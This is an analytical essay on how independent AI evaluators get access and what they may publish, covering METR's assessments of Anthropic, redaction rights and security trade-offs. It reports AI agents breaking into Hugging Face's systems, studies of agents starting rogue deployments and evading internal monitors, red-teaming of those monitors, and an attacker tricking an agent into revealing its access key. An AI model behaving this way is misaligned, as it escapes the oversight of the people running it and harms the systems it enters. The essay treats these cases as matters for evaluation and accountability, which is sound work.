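The Forum's conditions let a developer choose among the groups that qualify and pay the one it chooses, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the findings. They would therefore not turn the last row into the second. Under the old system, a plant in Gujarat could have met both conditions by paying a fixed fee to an auditor it knew to be lenient.

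*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for stricter outside checks, combines rules on independence with four "AI Assurance Levels". The levels range from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could use them to judge how thorough an evaluation was. An embedded evaluator could reach a high level because she has extensive access, but readers would still need to know who could end her contract.

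### Evaluators who depend on donors

Evaluators who refuse developers' money have received much of their funding from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that this money does not make evaluators independent, because billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support organizations that evaluate those companies, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators.

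One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight. Hedley used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and also worked for a philanthropic organization and a university center with ties to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded a charity that funded the groups inspecting oil companies. He also applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

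Bak-Coleman expects critics to reply that some of the investors have given their shares to charity and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that his argument is about the structure and how it looks to the public, rather than anyone's intentions. The Gujarat results give this some support, since the same auditors behaved differently under different terms.

But he documents only connections, not a case of an evaluator softening a report to please a donor, and some of the evaluators' conduct suggests independence. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained its models. In its October assessment, METR also told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

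The donors' interests are also harder to infer than an oil investor's. A donor with shares in Anthropic gains if its models look safe, while a donor who fears an AI catastrophe may prefer evaluators who find alarming results. The second donor's influence could affect which questions an evaluator asks, though it would not make her kinder to developers. For example, an organization funded to study whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon may never study whether AI discriminates against tenants.

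Industry experience also has benefits, because people who have worked at a developer know what records it keeps and which answers sound evasive. Fortune (2026) reported in January that a former head of policy at OpenAI had founded a nonprofit that calls for independent audits of the most advanced models. A rule against hiring anyone who has worked at a developer would worsen the shortage of evaluators.

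A better protection is to use evaluators with different funders and backgrounds. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 30 percent chance of missing a serious problem. The chance that all three miss it is about 3 percent (0.3³) if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 30 percent if they always miss the same problems. The Forum's letter asks developers to embed several organizations with different expertise, but its minimum conditions do not mention donors who own shares in a developer. Evaluators could at least publish their large donors' holdings, and a scheme could require each team to include one evaluator that shares no funder with the others.

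### Who benefits from an evaluation

Some critics think the whole system serves developers, however honest the evaluators are. A company can advertise a good result to draw attention away from other problems. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software built on photographs it took from the internet. Clearview claimed perfect accuracy for every demographic group under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, but this did not address the complaint that it had no right to the photographs.

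The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) made the related criticism that companies could choose which AI evaluations to run, and that nothing ensured a bad result would keep an unsafe product off the market. Embedded evaluators see far more than outsiders did in 2024, but the criticism still applies wherever a developer can receive a bad report and release the model anyway.

An evaluation can benefit both the developer and the public. A developer that has taken real precautions benefits from an evaluator who can confirm it, and so do its customers. The test of an evaluation is whether an unfavorable report can hurt the developer. The most polluting plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because an accurate audit could lead to a heavy penalty.

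The AI industry could run the body that sets standards for evaluators. Such a body would have expertise and money from the start, but its members could write standards they already met and accredit evaluators they liked. A standards body can be outside government without belonging to the firms it oversees. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created after the Enron scandal, is a private nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them.

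An article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a US bill under which experts outside the AI companies would judge whether the companies' safety plans keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. The article argues that the bill would create a market for independent verification and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. More evaluators would help, because assigning them at random or choosing among those without conflicts of interest requires a large enough pool. But drivers used the market for emissions tests to find lenient inspectors. If developers can choose their own verifiers, a larger market will give them a greater number of lenient ones to choose from.

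## Who decides what is published

An evaluator may have deep access to the right model and no financial reason to please its developer, but the public learns only what she is free to publish. Suppose she works inside a company and finds that its monitoring software misses a third of the dangerous actions its AI agents attempt. Depending on her contract, the public might read that figure, read only that the monitoring has gaps, see a note that the company removed a finding, or never learn that an evaluation took place.

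### Vetoes, redactions and silent exits

A developer's strongest power over a report is a *veto*, the right to block all of it. A redaction right is narrower because it lets the developer remove only parts of the report, and its scope depends on the contract. A contract can limit redactions to listed categories, such as unrepaired security holes or training methods, or it can let the developer remove any non-public information. The broader wording covers almost everything evaluators learn inside a company, since they go there to see non-public information.

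Two other terms affect whether readers know that something is missing. The evaluator may have the right to disclose that the developer redacted material, and perhaps whether her conclusions depended on it. The developer may have the right to *exit silently*, withdrawing partway through without the public learning that it took part.

| Term | What a reader can infer from a published report | What the reader can't tell |
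|---|---|---|
| Veto | The developer was willing to let this report out | How many other reports it blocked |
| Redaction of any non-public information | What the evaluator concluded | Whether the missing evidence was secret or only embarrassing |
| Redaction by listed category | What kinds of information may be missing | The details within those categories |
| Right to disclose redactions | Whether there are gaps and, under the best terms, whether they matter | What the gaps contain |
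| Silent exit | How the companies that stayed did | Whether others left, and why |

A silent exit makes the companies in a report look better than the industry as a whole. Suppose an evaluator finds serious problems at 30 percent of companies, and half of those leave before publication while all the others stay. Only about 18 percent of the companies in the report would then have serious problems. Readers could correct for this if they knew how many companies had left. A company might leave because its lawyers objected or its staff were busy, so readers could not conclude much from a departure alone. But companies would have more reason to stay if they expected to be asked why they left.

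The right to disclose redactions is most useful when it includes the right to say how they affect the conclusions. Readers who learn only that the company removed two passages cannot tell whether the cuts included the main finding or just details such as a server address. If the evaluator can add that her conclusions depended on one of the passages, readers know they are trusting her about evidence they cannot see.

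### A pilot with four companies

In early 2026 METR studied whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the terms. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report about all four.

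The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response. METR had more editorial independence than in its earlier work, when some companies had required it to submit reports for approval.

METR nevertheless wrote that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could leave silently until it had approved the use of its information. The companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Several details that supported METR's main claims were removed without a note in the text. Readers can therefore infer that METR knew of no other redaction it thought important, but they can't tell whether the companies removed anything else or whether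 a fifth company joined and left.

METR acknowledged that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It said this affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

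Leaving out weak claims is good editing, but it biases a report if the evaluator holds unflattering claims to a stricter standard than flattering ones. Readers of the pilot can't tell whether METR did this. The lack of comparisons between companies is a clearer loss. A regulator deciding where to look first would want to know which of the four companies monitored its agents worst, and publishing that would have given the company a strong reason to improve.

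These concessions may have been necessary to get four rival companies into one study, since no established template existed for such a project. METR stood by its conclusions but wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### Six days at OpenAI

A company that joins a pilot has time to prepare, whereas the investigation of OpenAI's agents began after they had broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to METR's *Updates*, METR outlined in July 2026 the questions that outsiders should answer after such an incident, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. It then investigated the Hugging Face incident during the six-day visit by three researchers that Goyal and colleagues describe.

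The seven questions agreed in advance limited the report differently from OpenAI's right to redact anything non-public. The investigators still know an answer that OpenAI redacts, but they may never look into a question that isn't on the list. If they had noticed signs of an earlier break-in on the fourth day, the agreement might not have let them pursue it. A reader who found no mention of earlier break-ins therefore could not conclude that there had been none.

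The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they couldn't test whether it would do the same thing again in the same situation, which is one of the first things an independent scientist would want to try.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks readers still got most of what they needed. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they should not also have to trust evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions.

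Cotra gives three reasons for this standard. AI companies learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, because private sharing between competitors is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid AI development, could help write safety standards if they knew more. And if evaluators have to show their evidence, readers can tell which evaluators are rigorous and which are merely friendly to the companies.

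Cotra thinks the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this standard. METR published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code, and she believes a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. Her employer wrote the report, however, and she is judging only the questions METR asked. If she is right, a broad redaction right can still leave readers with a fair amount to examine. Evidence about a break-in can embarrass a company while revealing little that would help its rivals build a better model.

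### The September promises

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Amodei was referring to findings, and an evaluator who is free to publish a finding may still have to leave out the evidence for it.

The AI Evaluator Forum, the group of research organizations that includes METR, asked for more in its open letter that month. As The News International summarizes the letter, evaluators should be free to publish their results and should have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors. They should also be able to reach the board of directors, and the company should not retaliate against them. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed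 the letter.

Access to the board matters most when the company can redact the public report, because directors can still read a damaging finding that was redacted and order management to act on it. Directors also have a duty to the company, so telling them is no substitute for telling the public.

The contract negotiations were harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One of the two said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

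Both measures would make evaluations less useful for accountability. An engineer may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is observing. If the ban on working at two companies covered whole organizations, it could make a study like METR's four-company pilot impossible.

Evaluators can instead take their own precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It restricts the most sensitive facts to the researchers directly involved, who refer to these facts by codename. They include which developer's unreleased model METR is testing. A developer would still have to trust METR to enforce these rules.

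A third person, who knew about earlier dealings with the companies, told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. The disagreement is about what the evaluator may make public, so better security inside the evaluator's organization would not settle it.

According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Reuters' sources said that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least October 5. One source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications. It kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve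 whole reports. It told Reuters that it usually removes secret details and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

Stan also mentions a contract seen by Reuters that describes AI companies as already letting evaluators publish confidential details without consent. Such terms would be much more generous than those of METR's pilot, in which each company decided what non-public information METR could disclose.

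Anthropic's reply was more accurate about what it did than about what its contracts allowed. A week after the Reuters story, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review and redact any part of it. They wrote it for METR, which was not a new firm and had reviewed Anthropic's work since 2025. But Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions while it reviewed their draft. They had started work before Anthropic announced new terms for evaluators, and they expected later engagements to be different.

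Because of that disclosure, readers know the published review is complete, but they can't know whether the reviewers wrote more gently because Anthropic could have blocked the whole review.

### Employee-like access

Anthropic announced on October 15 that a METR team would get access close to an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of it could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information privately and share evidence and conclusions about the risks. Anthropic wanted them to understand its systems nearly as well as it did.

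Under this arrangement, the evaluator examines the evidence on the public's behalf. The public has to trust her more than it would a scientist who publishes all her data, so it matters more who appointed her, who pays her and what she is allowed to say about the evidence she leaves out.

Three weeks later METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The project had begun in August, before the new approach was announced. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That is nearly 140 person-days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

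METR saw far more than an outsider could. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from different stages of training, the amount of computing used, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and never asked for access to those models.

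Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

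### What a reader of the November assessment can check

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR saw but could not describe publicly included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (better methods that get more from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table below lists this evidence alongside what METR did publish.

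| Question | What METR published | What readers must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are Anthropic's test scores rising? | An estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, a margin of error and the results of other analyses | Anthropic's records of how its unreleased models scored |
| Do the intermediate measures point the same way? | That METR considered them | The measures, and how well they agree with the test scores |
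| How fast are Anthropic's methods improving? | That METR saw estimates | The estimates |
| Will anything soon slow progress down? | That METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration | The analysis of the possible bottlenecks |
| What does Anthropic expect from a future model? | That forecasts exist | The forecasts |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | A guess of about 80 percent, and some of what staff said | How the missing evidence supports that guess |

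Readers can examine the first row most closely. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa notes that this interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models to include.

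Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Across that range, a year would have brought between 13 and 35 months of progress at the old rate. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

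A skeptical reader can follow all of this and still find an estimate of 1.1 or 1.4 more convincing. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on tasks with a clear goal, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. METR based that judgment partly on the evidence Anthropic removed. It would have to show that evidence to persuade the skeptic, but its contract did not let it publish the material.

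The estimate that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration is even harder to check. If the pace has doubled and the causes simply add up, AI adds 0.8 times the old rate of progress and other causes add 0.2. AI would add about 0.24 if the true pace is 1.3 times the old one, and 1.6 if it is 3 times. Even if 80 percent were exactly right, AI's contribution could vary more than sixfold within the range METR considered unsurprising.

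The public evidence on AI's share of the speedup is mixed and comes mostly from what Anthropic's staff told METR. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI now let them try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Nobody could derive the 80 percent figure from these answers without knowing what else METR had seen.

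### What only an insider could have found

According to Brinsa, Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than two times. METR could compare this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private version's numbers that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

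The public statement was defensible, because Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But someone who read only the public version would have formed a different impression from someone who read both. A critic with an ordinary account could have tested Anthropic's products for years without discovering that the versions differed.

Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at the public models could explain Anthropic's recent progress as a single jump with Claude Mythos. Scores for Anthropic's unreleased models made a lasting acceleration seem more likely and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

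METR was also able to disagree with Anthropic in public despite the redaction right. On the same day and under the same redaction terms, it published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold that applied to them.

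Other projects inside the companies have produced findings that are easier to act on. METR lists two exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which researchers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. In both, the researchers found weaknesses the company had not known about. Outsiders could not have run these tests, because the agents and the monitoring software operate only inside the company.

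Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, made the same case on social media. Brinsa reports that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This last risk concerns safety as well as profit, since a warning about accelerating AI would do some harm if competitors could use it to accelerate.

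METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would also have preferred fewer redactions, but was willing to accept them if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the study.

### What the public could not test

By Cotra's standard, the November assessment did much worse than the Hugging Face report. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on a hard scientific question as well as its honesty. Members of METR's team disagreed about the central estimate even after seeing the confidential evidence, and an outside scientist can't work out which of them was right.

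Mowshowitz infers that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That is a reasonable guess, since METR found the unpublished evidence especially informative. But METR also thought much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another scientist who read it might be less convinced than METR.

Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The check would have covered how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It may have mattered more for accountability than the rest of the assessment, because it would have shown how much Anthropic devotes to safety, whereas how fast the company is moving is partly a scientific question. Readers know about the dropped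 check only because METR was able to disclose it, and they can't tell whether the result would have embarrassed Anthropic.

METR also warned that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. It had described similar pressure in the pilot, so the new terms had not removed it. One team member had also discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Both problems would matter less if the evidence were public, because anyone who suspected METR of being too lenient could redo the analysis.

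Some changes to the terms would let others check more without publishing the secrets immediately. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than METR or Anthropic, could read the unredacted assessment and report whether the conclusions followed from the evidence. A neutral referee could privately review each proposed redaction and reject any that protected the company only from embarrassment. Anthropic could also agree to release redacted details after a year or explain why they were still sensitive. If it is improving its models twice as fast as it used to, details about its training methods should lose their value to competitors sooner.

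All three changes need the developer's agreement. Mowshowitz supports having Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment, which would not require Anthropic's agreement.

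## Security, misuse and trade secrets as reasons to limit access

Developers have serious reasons to give deep access to only a few outsiders. Nobody can recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them, and every organization that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. If each outside group with a copy independently had a 5 percent chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft among twenty groups would be about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰).

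Regular partners also have more reason to keep secrets than one-time auditors do, because they would lose their ongoing work with the developer if they leaked something. The same dependence may make their reports gentler. Because most access is voluntary, a developer that couldn't choose its evaluators might admit none. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that developers can currently refuse terms they dislike. They also warn that a badly written law requiring outside evaluations could seriously compromise the security of models.

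### Four risks

Theft of the weights is mainly a danger when the auditor holds a copy. A thief can remove most of the model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a few harmful examples. Partial access can also reveal information about the model. Casper and colleagues think a small subset of the weights would be fairly safe to share, but that the results of multiplying weights by the signals passing through them might let someone reconstruct the model. Even word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design.

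An honest critic is no more likely to have its model access or data stolen than an honest partner with the same security. METR, which several developers trust with unreleased models, had two security incidents in 2026. METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker found an app that a researcher had accidentally left open to the internet, and got an AI agent running there to reveal its access key. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, though the key worked only on public models. In May METR accidentally exposed a database that contained some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR believes that hackers who were probing its systems at the time did not get in. A small campaign group might have weaker security than METR, but a developer can check the group's security directly.

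Anyone with an account on a version of a model that answers harmful requests can misuse it without having a copy of the weights. Evaluators often need such an account to find out the most a model can do. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's security team compromised a web browser so that a hacker's site could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*. Critics and partners could both lose a password, even if they are honest. The attacker who stole METR's key could have done much more harm with a key to a model without safeguards.

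Commercial methods leak mostly through documents and conversations with staff. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival could save a lot of money by learning them early. Anthropic gave this risk as its reason for redacting METR's November assessment. An honest critic can pose a greater risk of leaks than an honest partner, because a reporter who hasn't agreed to confidentiality might publish a training method in good faith. Most of this difference disappears if the reporter accepts the same confidentiality terms as the partner. Casper and colleagues argue that developers' own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to rivals, since rivals regularly try to hire them.

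Some of the information developers keep secret is what an auditor is looking for. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may keep its training data private partly to protect itself from copyright claims or blame for mishandling data. In 2021 Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI law, said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

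Chat logs and training data can also expose users who never agreed to take part in an audit, and privacy law may forbid the developer from sharing the data. The risk depends on the form of the data. The share of conversations about dieting reveals little about anyone, while a full conversation may identify the person who wrote it. A scientist can often work with totals, but a journalist may want to find a teenager who was harmed and talk to the family, so an honest critic can pose the greater privacy risk. The journalist could instead ask a support group for introductions to people willing to talk, much as Eticas did in Spain.

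### Audits in bad faith

Some auditors won't be honest. A competitor could apply for access to learn a developer's methods, and a campaigner could collect a model's worst answers and present them as typical. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1 percent of questions about dieting, a campaigner who asks 1,000 such questions will get about ten harmful answers. Publishing only those ten would make the chatbot look far worse than it is. An auditor who learned of a serious flaw early could also bet on the company's shares falling.

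US law requires financial auditors to avoid conflicts of interest, and regulators stop them from using what they learn for personal gain. A scheme for AI could bar rivals from a developer's internals and make auditors declare who funds them. But it should not ignore every report from someone with an interest in the result. Employees of Cohere helped show how private testing inflated scores on Chatbot Arena, even though Cohere competes with the companies they criticized.

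A developer needs a way to correct a false report, but it doesn't need a veto. One possible procedure has four steps:

1. The auditor finishes testing and gives an independent body a dated record of every prompt and reply.
2. She sends the developer her factual claims and gives it a fixed time to answer, perhaps ten working days.
3. She corrects any mistakes. If she and the developer still disagree, a referee whom neither of them chose checks the record and rules on the facts.
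4. She publishes on the agreed date and includes the developer's reply and any ruling.

The researcher must be free to publish on time even if the referee is late. Otherwise, the developer could block the report by prolonging the dispute. The developer may fix the flaw while it waits, which is good for users, and the dated record would stop it from denying that the flaw existed. The record would also show if a campaigner had left out 990 harmless answers.

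### Safeguards for deep access

With *remote queries*, an auditor can study a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. She sends an instruction, such as a request to fine-tune the model on her examples, and gets back only the result. In one version, she develops her tests on a mock model and mock data, then submits them to run on the real ones. Some combinations of results could let her reconstruct the model, so Casper and colleagues suggest letting developers object to specific requests and having someone adjudicate the objections. The adjudicator has to be independent, or the developer could block any request likely to embarrass it.

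A *supervised room* gives her more freedom. She works at the developer's site, on machines she can't copy from, and can examine the weights directly. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is partly similar. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Anthropic chose METR and supplies the equipment, whereas the international agency employs its own inspectors.

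In *staged disclosure*, auditors start with less sensitive material and see more as they need it, and the public may see less than the auditors do. For the 2025 sabotage review, Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so METR could compare them and see what would be withheld from the public.

Auditors can also restrict information within their own organizations. METR labels its documents and chat channels with its six confidentiality levels. Only researchers evaluating a model can query it or read its answers, and they use a separate, restricted copy of METR's code. New employees practice answering awkward questions. METR warns them that if they say they don't have access to one model, refusing to answer about the next will suggest that they have access to it. These measures still depend on people applying them correctly. For example, the database that METR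 exposed in May wasn't supposed to contain sensitive data.

They also restrict what evaluators can say. METR's staff may not comment on AI companies based on non-public information, and outside official communications they are asked to avoid sweeping statements, such as "no lab is close to this capability". This protects the companies' secrets but leaves the public dependent on METR's official reports, which the companies may be able to redact.

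### Keeping the test secret from the developer

A developer that runs the auditor's tests on its own servers can usually see them. Bucknall and colleagues call the need to protect both sides the problem of *mutual privacy*. Let P_M be the information the developer wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E the information the evaluator needs from the developer. If these sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. Let P_E be what the evaluator wants to keep from the developer, and R_M what the developer needs from her. The problem is mutual when both overlaps contain something:

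P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An evaluator may need to examine training data that the developer wants to keep secret. The developer may want to monitor her work to check that she isn't misusing the model, but monitoring would reveal her test questions.

Test questions lose much of their value if they end up in the model's training data, because the model can then do well by remembering the answers. Questions about weapons or hacking may be dangerous in themselves. Evaluators may also need to hide their methods, since a developer that knows them could make the model behave differently during a test. Volkswagen installed software that recognized an official emissions test from signs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position, and made the pollution controls work properly only during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when a test is happening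 and controls the model throughout.

Developers sometimes promise not to keep a customer's queries, but an evaluator may have no way to check. Bucknall and colleagues discuss three possible solutions:

- **A trusted intermediary** would see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but both sides have to trust the intermediary, and the developer has to give up some control.
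- **Zero-knowledge proofs**, such as FlashProve's, hide the weights from the auditor, but the auditing systems that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed still let the developer see the whole audit. They knew of no cryptographic method that could prove a developer wasn't recording an evaluator's queries.
- **Secure enclaves** (trusted execution environments) could run a private test on a private model. An early demonstration could run only standard benchmark tests, and the evaluator had to be told the model's architecture.

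An intermediary is therefore the most practical choice for now, at least for tests more complicated than a benchmark.

An audit can suffer when evaluators keep their methods secret from the developer. After an early evaluation by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behavior if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could give evaluators more information about the model without learning what they plan to test. The evaluators might spend time rediscovering things the developer already knew, but their results would be more independent.

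### Who should do the screening

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos was too dangerous for general release and gave selected organizations supervised access to find and fix security holes. Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among them. These were sensible choices, since many people depend on their software and services. But Anthropic was also choosing who could check its claims about the model's danger, and skeptics outside the group could not run the same tests.

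If access is dangerous, someone should screen applicants, but the developer should do it only if there is a further reason to think it is the best judge. Its record on that is mixed. It knows its own security weaknesses better than anyone, but it also has an interest in keeping critics out. The developer could be allowed to object to an applicant on listed security grounds, with an independent body ruling on the objection. This would use the developer's knowledge without giving the developer the final decision.

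The body could apply the same conditions to partners and critics.

| Risk | Condition for access | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The weights stay on the developer's servers, or the auditor passes a security test | An outside security firm |
| Misuse without safeguards | Identity checks, and a separate key for each person with usage alerts | The developer, with a right of appeal |
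| Leaks of methods | A confidentiality agreement, and no simultaneous work on a rival's products | The body that accredits auditors |
| Exposure of users | Totals by default, and full conversations only for a stated reason | A privacy regulator |

Some critics would fail these tests, and a newspaper might refuse the confidentiality agreement. Both could still use ordinary accounts.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that each developer engage at least one qualified evaluator, with governments and industry setting the standards for who qualifies. A developer could still choose the most lenient qualified evaluator.

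### The comparison with bank examiners

When Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to embed evaluators at Anthropic, he cited banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. SE Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Bank examiners show that outsiders can work inside a company for years and see its confidential records without the company choosing them. Unlike embedded evaluators, they work for the government, so the bank can't replace them with someone friendlier, and the law gives them power over the bank. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, cites Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert who heads the University of Wyoming's law school. Hill said that examiners at large banks can order a bank to stop a line of business,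 limit its growth or force changes in its management, and in extreme cases can close it. The evaluators Amodei proposed could only investigate and report.

These powers also make publication less important. US bank examiners generally keep their findings confidential, but a bank still has to act on them. An AI evaluator who can't order a developer to do anything depends much more on what she can publish, so a developer's right to redact her findings weakens her more than secrecy weakens an examiner. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW, told CNBC that evaluators like his team have no veto over a release. They can make sure the developer knows about a risk before it decides.

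Hill thought that evaluators would resemble an internal compliance department if a company picks them, restricts them and can ignore them. Deb Raji, who has proposed an independent board to certify AI auditors, pointed out that nobody can declare themselves a bank examiner, and that a bank can't appoint one.

A government-appointed examiner would need rules to enforce. Hill noted that frontier AI has no rulebook that defines what conduct is forbidden or what happens after a serious finding. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Because expertise is scarce, a regulator might also have to hire from the developers it supervises.

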